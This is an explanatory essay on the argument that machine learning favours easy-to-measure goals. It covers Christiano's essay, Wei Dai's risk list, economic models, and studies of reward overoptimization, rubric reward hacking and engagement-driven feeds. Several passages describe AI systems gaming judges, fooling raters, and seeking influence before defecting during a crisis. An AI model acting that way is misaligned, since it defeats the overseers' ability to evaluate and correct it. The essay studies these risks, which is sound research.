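# How machine learning favors easy-to-measure goals over what people want

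## The argument in "What failure looks like" and its entry in Wei Dai's list

Machine learning builds software by automatically adjusting a system until it scores well on some measure, instead of having engineers write its rules by hand. Some researchers in AI safety argue that this method helps much more with goals whose success is easy to measure soon after acting, such as getting clicks on a page or reducing the crimes reported to the police, than with goals whose success shows late, unclearly or only on reflection, such as living well or understanding a political issue. On this view, society could gradually lose control of its direction because the pursuit of easy-to-measure goals would determine more and more of what happens.

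The best-known statement of the argument is Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, posted it on 17 March 2019 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two sites where alignment is discussed. He noted that none of its concerns were new, and much of the vocabulary is also older. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people pursue instead of the goal they care about, as when a school pursues test scores instead of learning. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. For example, teachers judged on test scores can drill students for the test. The law has several forms, which differ in how the measure fails.

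In training by trial and error, a system makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure shifts the system toward whatever scored well. The procedure needs so many scores that each one has to take few resources to produce and arrive soon after the attempt.

### Part I: "You get what you measure"

Christiano opens with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or can build a predictive model of his behavior and search it for actions that end in a vote for Alice. Both techniques suit any goal that people can measure over a short period. They don't suit the task of helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because the answer depends on whether her election would help create the kind of society he wants, and nobody can measure that quickly. A helper has to understand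 the problem and why a given kind of help would lead to a good outcome. The helper still needs data, but also has to understand what to learn from them.

The essay gives five pairs of goals that differ in this way. Christiano credits Wei Dai, another writer on the two forums, with clarifying the first pair.

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them figure out what is true |
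| Reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Improving reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing effective control over resources |

People already find the goals in the left-hand column easier to pursue. Christiano claims that machine learning will widen the gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search very large spaces of possible actions. This adds to existing institutional pressures that reward measurable results. He writes that human thinking and talking about the future now has a powerful influence on it, but that this influence weakens in relative terms as reasoning "honed by trial-and-error" grows stronger.

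Christiano expects people to try to harness the new power by building proxies for what they care about, and he sketches how four of these go wrong. Profit is supposed to measure the value corporations deliver to consumers, but corporations end up earning it mostly through manipulation, captured regulators, extortion and theft. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but eventually their advisers merely persuade them that they have. Police forces reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and coercing people who might complain. Lawmakers first pass laws that seem to address real problems, then laws that damage the public's ability to perceive problems at all. Christiano offers these as illustrations, without data. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who admired the essay,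 called it light on concrete details when he nominated it for a retrospective review.

In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper," people cope for a while by improving bad proxies or banning the worst abuses. As the system grows more complex, fixing it becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning and requires trial and error, which also optimizes for something easy to measure. The combined effect of millions of optimizing systems then works against reformers. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people remain divided because people really are getting richer for a time and the trouble resembles ordinary lobbying or corruption. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

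### The argument as a set of premises

Sam Clarke, who worked on the essay during a research fellowship, found Part I more nebulous than the rest of it. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, condensed it into five steps. The last step joins two claims that call for different kinds of evidence, and with those separated the argument has six premises:

1. People find easy-to-measure goals easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones. (Society)
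2. As long as intent alignment remains unsolved, machine learning adds more to the pursuit of easy-to-measure goals than to the pursuit of hard-to-measure ones. (Machine learning)
3. People design proxies for what they care about and deploy AI systems that optimize them, in law enforcement, legislation and the market. (Society)
4. People give these systems more and more influence, until the systems that run law enforcement, say, make all of its decisions. (Society)
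5. The proxies come apart from the goals that people care about. (Machine learning, although human institutions show the same pattern)
6. By then people cannot take the influence back, and they permanently lose some of their ability to steer. (Society)

Few people dispute the first premise. In the comments, Tobias Baumann questioned whether AI would make matters worse but agreed that people often optimize for what is easy to measure, especially in organizations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further and asked whether Part I was a forecast or a description of a decline already under way. But if the pattern predates machine learning, it isn't evidence for the second premise, which is about how much machine learning adds to it. Goodhart's law isn't evidence for the second premise either, because it would hold even if technology sped up every goal equally. It bears on the fifth premise.

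Under the sixth premise, a bad period becomes a permanent loss. Clarke calls this lock-in, a state that people can no longer reverse even if they want to, and most of his post is about how it might happen.

Intent alignment, the condition in the second premise, applies to the whole essay, whose two parts Christiano presents as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment." In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained the term as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do." In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano considers an assistant that sets out to buy apples for someone who does not want them. He counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what the person wants and has only mistaken what that is. By contrast, a system that keeps raising Bob's reported satisfaction while his life gets worse may understand what Bob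 wants, but it is trying to raise his reported satisfaction instead.

As Clarke reads it, Part I therefore describes a world where engineers can deploy powerful systems that pursue easy-to-measure objectives, don't know how to make them pursue hard-to-measure ones, and have let AI take over a very large share of the economy. Christiano did not consider this the most likely future. He told a commenter that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

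Part II of the essay describes a different failure. Training may produce systems that seek influence for themselves, and these would score well because performing well is a way to gain influence. They could behave usefully for years and then, during a crisis, stop cooperating all at once.

### Christiano's later qualifications

Christiano narrowed the argument in later discussions. Baumann had objected that an inability to pursue hard-to-measure goals looked like a limit of current methods, which a generally intelligent system should overcome. Christiano largely agreed. He used "machine learning" to mean a few particular technologies, which either "try a bunch of things and do more of what works" or choose the option that a model predicts will work. He called the advantage for easy-to-measure goals "not a general or necessary feature of AI," though he thought that getting past it would in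 some real sense require solving alignment. The second premise is therefore a claim about one family of methods, and better methods could make it false.

About two years later, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the phrase "trial and error" in the discussion of his post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. He pointed out that a system with a detailed understanding of the world does not need to proceed by trial and error. Christiano replied that "it's only us who are operating by trial and error." People do not understand what goes on inside the systems, so they choose among them by results, which are not available for some goals. This version of the argument is better than the essay's because it still holds for systems that reason well. But engineers select a system on results they can see within days or months, and the argument still needs to explain what that system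 will pursue over years. Christiano acknowledged that the essay had glossed over this point. He also thought it quite likely that his story was unrealistic in a number of ways.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, complained that readers believed Christiano's scenarios involved no seizure of power by force, and cited a Vox article as evidence. Christiano answered that robot armies belonged to Part II. In Part I he imagined systems that really do avoid killing people, and the deeper problem is that some facts are too complicated for people to follow. But he expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before a singularity, a period of explosive technological growth, and he conceded that to an onlooker the events of Part I "could be pretty brief," coming perhaps a year before an outright takeover. He had focused on that period because he saw it as containing the last chances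 to act.

The concession is hard to reconcile with the essay's phrase "slow-rolling catastrophe" and with the last sentence of Part I, which describes human values surviving as one minor force among the stars. Christiano called that sentence the worst offender. Shulman doubted that the intermediate state would be stable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align further systems and undo harms such as click-maximizing feeds, while people who had lost that power would soon lose nearly everything else.

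In a still later qualification, the most consequential one, Christiano wrote that he regarded catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a subset or framing of "misaligned power-seeking," and that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become locked in. On this view, the sixth premise is no longer purely a claim about society, since people fail to take influence back chiefly because AI systems hold on to it. The two parts of the essay also become harder to separate. Without power-seeking systems, there would still be the milder problem that AI is less useful for challenges that give no quick feedback, such as improving governance. Christiano called that a missed opportunity and did not count it as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential.

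### Wei Dai's list

*The main sources of AI risk?* by Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) appeared on 21 March, four days after Christiano's essay. Dai wrote the original list alone in a couple of hours, and Kokotajlo became a coauthor the next January after offering to maintain it. Dai wanted the list to be complete enough that avoiding everything on it would mostly eliminate existential risk from AI. The first version had 26 entries, and later additions brought the total to 35. Kokotajlo admitted in the comments that he had made only one or two edits instead of giving the list the encyclopedic treatment he had planned.

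The fifth entry on Dai's list is "ML differentially accelerating easy to measure goals," which means that machine learning speeds up progress on easily measured goals more than on others. Dai gives no argument for the entry, so its inclusion suggests that Dai thought the risk distinct enough to name, but adds no evidence that it is real. Dai listed it separately from the third entry, "Misspecified or incorrectly learned goals/values," and the fourth, "Inner optimizers" (systems that arise inside a trained model and pursue aims of their own). The sixth entry is Christiano's influence-seeking behavior, which Dai suspected might be a combination of the third and fourth. The fifth and sixth entries correspond to the two parts of Christiano's essay. Dai warned that the entries overlap and that some are causes or subcategories of others.

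Dai's entry drops Christiano's condition about intent alignment, and an exchange under Christiano's essay may explain why. Dai had proposed several scenarios that the essay seemed to leave out, including AI-powered propaganda so effective that it "makes all humans effectively insane." Christiano considered this a separate problem, not related to intent alignment as such. To Dai it looked like an extreme case of machine learning helping people get what they can measure. The difference matters in a case like Bob's. A system that wins his vote for Alice's campaign may be doing exactly what the campaign wants, and so be aligned with its operator, without making Bob any better able to judge whether the vote serves him. A shift in the balance between persuasion and understanding can do harm even when no individual system has the wrong goal.

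Dai had already raised a related concern in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, which Dai posted in February 2019. Dai doubted that AI would help much with deep philosophical questions, especially compared with how far it would speed up technology. Shah replied that the relevant question was whether the gap between technology and philosophy would grow faster than it would have without AI. He suggested it might even shrink, since humans are only barely capable of philosophy and so leave more room for improvement, though he called this intuition fragile and probably wrong. The claim in the fifth entry that AI "differentially" favors measurable tasks needs the same comparison. Evidence that AI does better at measurable tasks than at unmeasurable ones is not enough, because people do too.

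Dai also objected to how Christiano presented the risk. Dai argued that AI risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of many separate failures would be enough for disaster, and that no single scenario clearly covers most of the probability. Readers remember a vivid story and may come to treat it as the main or only danger "unless you really hammer the point that it's just one risk out of many."

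## Why machine learning advances measurable goals faster

### Searching with a score

In one common form of trial-and-error training, a system attempts the same task many times. Each attempt changes the system's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) in proportion to the attempt's score minus the average score. This makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

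Suppose a model writes 64 programs for one task and five of them pass all the tests. Training strengthens whatever set those five apart, and more of the next 64 will probably pass. Now suppose the model talks with 64 voters like Christiano's Bob to help each one decide whether Alice deserves a vote. When the conversations end, nobody knows which ones helped. Without scores, the algorithm cannot calculate which conversations were better than average, so it has no basis for changing the model. Engineers could ask the voters whether they feel better informed, but training would then strengthen whatever produces that feeling.

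How much engineers gain from search depends on what each score costs, how soon it arrives and how reliable it is. With $1,000, they can score 1,000 attempts at $1 each, or 10 if an expert has to judge each one for $100. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10 is only 1.5 above it. Speed matters because each round of training builds on the one before. If a policy's effects take a year to appear, engineers can complete only one round a year, even if they test many policies at once. Unreliable scores reduce the gain from extra attempts. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, picking the top scorer out of 1,000 attempts gains about as much as picking the best of 12 with a perfect score.

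Machine learning can help even where no score exists. Language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which teaches them much of the human skill at explaining and advising that the text contains. But imitation alone provides no way to identify an answer better than the ones people wrote. Search with a good score can find better answers, and this is the main reason to expect machine learning to advance easy-to-measure goals faster than others.

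### Ten hours of work

A small calculation shows how this could change the way people spend their time. Someone has ten hours to divide between measured work, *a*, and unmeasured work, *b*, and the value of the result is √a + √b. The square roots mean that each further hour on the same kind of work adds less than the hour before. If AI makes measured work four times as productive and doesn't change unmeasured work, the value becomes √(4a) + √b. At the best split, an extra minute is worth the same in either kind of work, so 1/√a = 1/(2√b), or a = 4b.

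| Situation | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, best split | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| With AI, old split | 5 | 5 | 6.71 |
| With AI, best split | 8 | 2 | 7.07 |
| With AI, measured work only | 10 | 0 | 6.32 |

Moving from five measured hours to eight is a sensible response to a better tool, although it cuts the value of the unmeasured work from 2.24 to 1.41. Going from eight to ten, which drops unmeasured work altogether, is a mistake. Someone who does this is still better off than before AI, but would have done better by staying at five.

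Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why people might make that mistake. In their multitask model of incentives, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can tie pay only to measurable results. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a bigger bonus for measured results draws effort away from everything else. When the neglected work matters enough, the employer does better with a weak bonus or a fixed salary. In the ten-hour example, an employee who is paid only for measured output and finds both kinds of work equally tiring will spend all ten hours on measured work. AI strengthens this incentive because each hour moved to measured work now produces four times as much measured output.

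The example also assumes that one kind of value can replace the other. If the value were instead the product √a × √b, the best split would still be five hours of each after AI arrived, the value would double from 5 to 10, and spending all ten hours on measured work would be worth nothing. Whether AI makes it reasonable to shift toward measured work therefore depends on how much that work is worth on its own.

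### The cost of automating and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around a similar division. They treat measurable and unmeasurable work as complements, as in the product version above, so human time for unmeasured work becomes more valuable as AI makes the other kind abundant. Each task in the model has two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and it is higher for tasks whose outcome depends on many subtle variables. The cost to verify is

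cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience.

A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to prove good or bad, and someone has to be responsible for it in the meantime. Experienced people can often predict how a slow task will turn out, but they charge more.

A task is worth automating if automating it costs less than paying a person to do it. It is affordable to verify if checking it costs less than the most anyone would pay for the check. Together, these two conditions divide work into four zones.

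| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The measurability gap, Δm, is the share of all tasks worth automating, m_A, minus the share that people can afford to verify, m_H:

Δm = m_A − m_H

If 60% of tasks are worth automating and people can afford to verify 45%, the gap is 15 percentage points. Catalini and colleagues treat a positive gap as the mark of an economy where AI does work that nobody can afford to check. But the gap equals the Runaway Risk Zone (tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check) minus the Human Artisan Zone (tasks that people can afford to check but that aren't worth automating), because the Safe Industrial Zone counts toward both shares and cancels out. If the Runaway Risk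 and Human Artisan Zones each hold 20% of tasks, the gap is zero even though a fifth of all tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone.

This model is theoretical and does not measure any actual economy. It predicts that the gap will widen largely because it assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper while checking depends on scarce human time. The problem it describes also differs somewhat from Christiano's second premise, which is that machine learning gives less help with hard-to-measure goals. In the Runaway Risk Zone, AI is cheap and heavily used, but people lack a way to tell whether the result is any good.

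### Is measurability the right dividing line?

Tobias Baumann objected that the bias toward measurable goals is a limit of current methods. His objection narrows Christiano's claim to systems that try things and keep what scores well. Another commenter asked why such systems couldn't also try many measurements and keep the one that generalizes best. They could, and it might help, but someone would still have to judge which measurement best tracks the goal, and hard-to-measure goals are the ones for which people struggle to make that judgment.

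A critic on LessWrong asked why measurability should be singled out. Deep learning also did badly where data were scarce and where a task required understanding cause and effect, and one could tell a worrying story about each of those weaknesses. For example, a country's output is easy to measure every year, but there are at most a few hundred yearly figures to learn from. AI might therefore speed up microeconomics more than macroeconomics, even though both have numerical data.

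Rohin Shah replied that he expected deep learning to overcome the other weaknesses in time. He also expected models to end up doing what people mean instead of what they measure, but he thought this was the most likely of these hopes to fail. He found the point about data somewhat convincing, though less important as models learn more from unlabeled material. The output example shows that a goal needs more than a number to count as "easy to measure". Training needs many scores soon after the attempts, so one reliable figure a year is almost useless. Under that definition, much of the critic's point about data becomes part of the argument. Causal reasoning is a separate issue, on which Shah offered a forecast but no evidence.

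Richard Ngo's objection is harder to answer. He argued that engineers will train systems on tasks with quick feedback and rely on the skills to carry over to tasks with slow feedback. A person who is good at following instructions can follow a vague one in an unfamiliar field without being scored on every step. If training on thousands of short tasks produces a general motivation to follow instructions, that motivation has no particular bias toward what is easy to measure. He thought it much less likely that a system would learn "reduce reported crime" from short tasks and pursue it for years, because reducing reports over ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing them over a decade.

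Christiano agreed that the outcome depends on how training generalizes, but argued that a system's skills can generalize to longer tasks without generalizing from measurable goals to unmeasurable ones. "Follow the instruction" and "do what the person giving the instruction would rate highly" lead to the same behavior whenever the rater can see what happened, so training on ratings cannot distinguish them in those cases. When the rater can be fooled, pursuing the second goal earns a higher score.

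Ngo then distinguished the feedback that trains a system from the feedback people use to decide whether to keep it running. The second kind can cover years and cost far more per judgment, perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times more by another participant's estimate. Whole academic disciplines might study what a powerful system had done. Ngo thought the system would have little practice at gaming these evaluations because it never trained on them, and that people's trial and error over years would be too slow to select for systems that gamed them. Christiano expected the difference to be smaller. He thought developers would look for training methods that also produce good results in the expensive evaluations, and 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans seemed realistic to him as a training set. More important, he saw both kinds of feedback as human judgments of results, differing in cost, while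 what people really want is something else that they can hardly define.

Neither Ngo nor Christiano settled the question. Ngo's best point is that a system is bad at fooling people early in training, so it may learn to do as it is told before fooling people is rewarded. Christiano replied that models already seemed to respond to quirks of the rating process. He put the chance of a good generalization, if people really try, at at least 25% to 50% and at most 50% to 75%. Even by his estimate, the second premise could easily turn out false. But if good and bad generalizations look alike in every evaluation, people could not tell which one they had.

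### Evidence from mathematics and software

Mathematics offers an easily measured goal because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, with almost none of the effort a human referee would need. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a large set of results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Both the pace of discovery and the burden of checking what programs have not checked fit the argument that machine learning advances measurable goals faster.

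The search for software vulnerabilities has also sped up, and there too a working attack proves that the flaw is real. But a precise score that is easy to compute is not sufficient for rapid progress. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August by the AI evaluator METR, tracks records on seven problems with such scores, including file compression, computer chess and the training time of a small language model. Language models contributed to the records on two of the seven, but none shows a clear acceleration comparable to the one in mathematics or vulnerability discovery. People had been competing on many of these scores for years, which may have left fewer easy gains.

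Comparing different fields is a weak test because they differ in more than how easily work can be checked. METR ran a fairer test by judging the same pieces of code in two ways. It took AI-written fixes for known problems in open-source software and first ran the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. Then four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 of the fixes for three projects without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. To allow for inconsistent reviewing, METR also resubmitted human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR counted 68% as a full score.

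Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Across the five models, the share of problems solved was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests'. Some rejected fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others were only badly written. This is good evidence that AI did worse on the part of the job the tests did not score, and the human baseline shows that strict reviewing doesn't fully explain the gap. The comparison between AI and people is unequal, though, because the human fixes had already been through review and the models got one attempt with no feedback. METR thought better prompting might remove many of the faults.

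The study gives much weaker support for the second premise, which is about how fast the two kinds of performance improve. Scores by the maintainers' standard rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores on the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When only the leading model at each date is included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. In one of the three projects, scores by the maintainers' standard rose faster. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025 and is well behind current ones.

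Tests can also underestimate AI's abilities. OpenAI pointed out in a review of coding benchmarks that some tests check for one particular solution and reject others that work. METR looked for this in a small sample and found it in one of 27 problems, so it probably explains little of the gap.

### Do AI research tasks follow the same pattern?

OpenAI reported in November 2026 how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate from August to mid-October was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If anything, the agents did better on the task that is harder to check. Engineers can run the serving code, time it and compare its output with a known answer, but when a monitor overlooks a subtle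 fault, there may be no sign of it for days. The difficulty of the engineering seems a likelier explanation for the gap than ease of checking, though two types of task are too few to be sure.

The success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, but this rise is also hard to interpret because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The Rundown AI noted that an earlier OpenAI report, from September, left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, though those results would be the most useful to see. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that high-level planning was only a small part of what the agents did. That could mean they plan badly, or that researchers preferred to do the planning themselves.

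METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and warns that the result may not carry over to messier work. There is no matching figure for tasks without clear answers. A direct test of the second premise would need a trustworthy measure of progress on hard-to-measure goals, so the evidence will tend to cover only goals that are easy to measure.

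### Training on rubrics and AI judgments

Developers have also created scores for tasks that don't come with one. For open-ended work such as medical advice, experts can write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid, with points for each. A second model then marks each answer against the rubric, and the total becomes the training score. Other methods give an AI judge more general guidance. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers using written principles, and its judgments help train the system. The search described above can then begin, because a judgment that once took an expert's time now costs a few cents.

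This is the strongest reason to doubt that the bias will last, and it partly supports Baumann. It helps most where experts can recognize good work but could not previously judge enough of it. It helps less with goals whose success becomes clear only later. A rubric for political advice can check whether an answer gives both sides of a dispute, but not whether the reader will be glad of their vote in ten years. Rubrics and judges are also proxies that can fail when systems are optimized against them, and Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI judge may share the blind spots of the system it grades, giving people false confidence.

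FrontierScience, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific reasoning from around the end of 2025, uses rubrics to grade its research tasks. GPT-5.2, the best model in the first round, scored 25% on those tasks and 77% on olympiad-style problems. The research tasks may simply have been harder, and that model is now about a year old.

Current systems do some hard-to-score work well, including work on research ideas, whose value may not be clear until someone has spent months and a great deal of computing on them. In the interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop," and said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from the model GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The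 Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

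## How a proxy comes apart from the goal when it is optimized

The fifth premise of Christiano's argument is that proxies come apart from the goals that people care about. A proxy can fail in several ways, and some do much more damage than others. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four forms of the law:

- In the regressional form, choosing the option with the best score also selects for luck, because high scores come partly from errors in the measure.
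- In the extremal form, pushing the score very high leads into conditions where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds.
- In the causal form, the people pursuing the goal act in a way that breaks the link between goal and measure, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything more.
- In the adversarial form, somebody with different aims exploits the measure, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

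Several forms often occur together. Nobody can avoid the regressional form, since no measure is exact, but by itself it is fairly mild.

### When searching harder makes things worse

Suppose that every option has a true value, and that people see only a score, which is the value plus a random error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. With averages of 0, it is

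expected value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error).

Both variances are 1 here, so half of the winning score is value and half is luck. The winner is worth 1.77. Searching 10,000 options raises the winning score to 5.45 and its value to 2.72. The score now overstates the winner's value by more than before, but that value has still gone up, so random error of this kind cannot produce the harm that Christiano describes.

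Rare, very large errors in a proxy can undo the gains from optimizing it. Suppose the score is exactly right for 999 options in 1,000, but a fault adds between 10 and 1,000 points to the score of the remaining one. A search through 100 options has a 90% chance of missing the fault. A search through 10,000 will almost certainly find several faulty scores, and it will select the option with the largest error, whatever that option's true value.

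| Options searched | Winner's score, bell-curve error | Winner's value, bell-curve error | Winner's value, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | about 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | about 0 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values far more often than a bell curve allows. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the required score eventually brings the expected value back down to the average of all options, which is no better than choosing at random.

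When developers train a language model to earn a high score, they often penalize it for moving far from the original model, using KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). This penalty may not help, because a model that gives an answer scoring one million once in every 100,000 attempts raises its average score by 10 while behaving almost exactly as before. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer, and mostly found distributions close to a bell curve, so this failure remains a possibility that they did not observe. Their reassuring result for lighter tails also assumes that error and value are independent, which they doubt is true in practice.

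Optimizing a proxy can be worse than not optimizing only if something ties high scores to low value. Actions that change the measure itself can do this. Suppose an hour of police work prevents one crime that the victim would have reported, while an hour spent discouraging victims from reporting prevents two reports. A department that moves ten hours from prevention to discouragement will have ten fewer reports and ten more crimes, so the city will look safer even though crime has risen. As in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, effort goes to whatever is rewarded, but here the effort also makes reports a less accurate measure of crime.

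### Rising scores and falling quality in language models

To find out whether quality really falls, researchers have to track the proxy and the true score together, and collecting enough human ratings for that is expensive. Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans. They used its judgments to train smaller reward models, optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models' scores, and checked what the large one made of the results. Its score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. When they simply picked the best-scoring of *n* answers, the true score followed the curve

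true score = d(α − βd),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with searches of up to 60,000. They also pointed out that independent bell-curve error could not have caused the fall by itself. Either the error was not of that kind, or another form of Goodhart's law was at work.

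Those experiments used GPT-3 models. More recent ones test the rubrics and AI judges that developers now use for open-ended tasks. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In science, the score from Sonnet fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Even if one judge is stricter, a constant difference in strictness would not make one score fall while the other rises.

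Yang and colleagues slowed the decline by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on any single one. Late in training, this raised that model's scores by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. Stopping at the peak would have produced even higher scores, but developers would have needed the stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much, to identify the peak.

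A better judge during training solves only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak training judge with a strong one. Whenever the model in training earned credit for a criterion it had previously missed, they checked whether three leading models all rejected that credit. The rejected share in medicine grew from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, most often accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

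Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, other models that compared its answers without seeing a rubric preferred the ones from before training. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This may be because the rubrics gave points for desirable features but did not deduct points for faults, although the evidence for this explanation is only correlational. All these "true" scores also come from AI judges, though in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the three checking models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

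Collecting more human judgments raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain that is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimization adds nothing and may do harm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%. The reason is the same as in the selection example, where a hundred times as many options raised the winner's value by only about half. In tests across that range, with a reward model again standing in for people, the formula fitted well, though a plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest proxies. If the pattern holds for human judges, it is bad news for hard-to-measure goals, because each comparison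 may take an expert hours and the returns shrink quickly.

### Engagement on social media

Recommender systems are the main test outside the laboratory. A platform cannot observe whether a post was worth someone's time, so it predicts engagement instead. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

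*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) audited Twitter's algorithm in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose expressed more animosity toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

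When the researchers asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like these, the algorithm's selections scored 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological feed's across all tweets, but 0.18 lower for political tweets. Engagement was a weak but usable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but it was misleading for political tweets. Internal tests at Twitter had found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer, so engagement rose in both cases.

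Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the tweets users said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward opponents hardly changed. Ranking by stated preference could therefore show people less from those they disagree with. However, the simulation chose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform with a larger pool might find more civil tweets from opponents.

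A later study of the same platform, by then called X, suggests how engagement fails as a proxy for what users want. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their values and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. The values in posts from accounts that users followed correlated positively with their stated values, at 0.30 on average. The values that the algorithm amplified correlated slightly negatively with them, at −0.15. In a replication, the negative correlation appeared only among Democrats, and the correlation among Republicans was close to zero.

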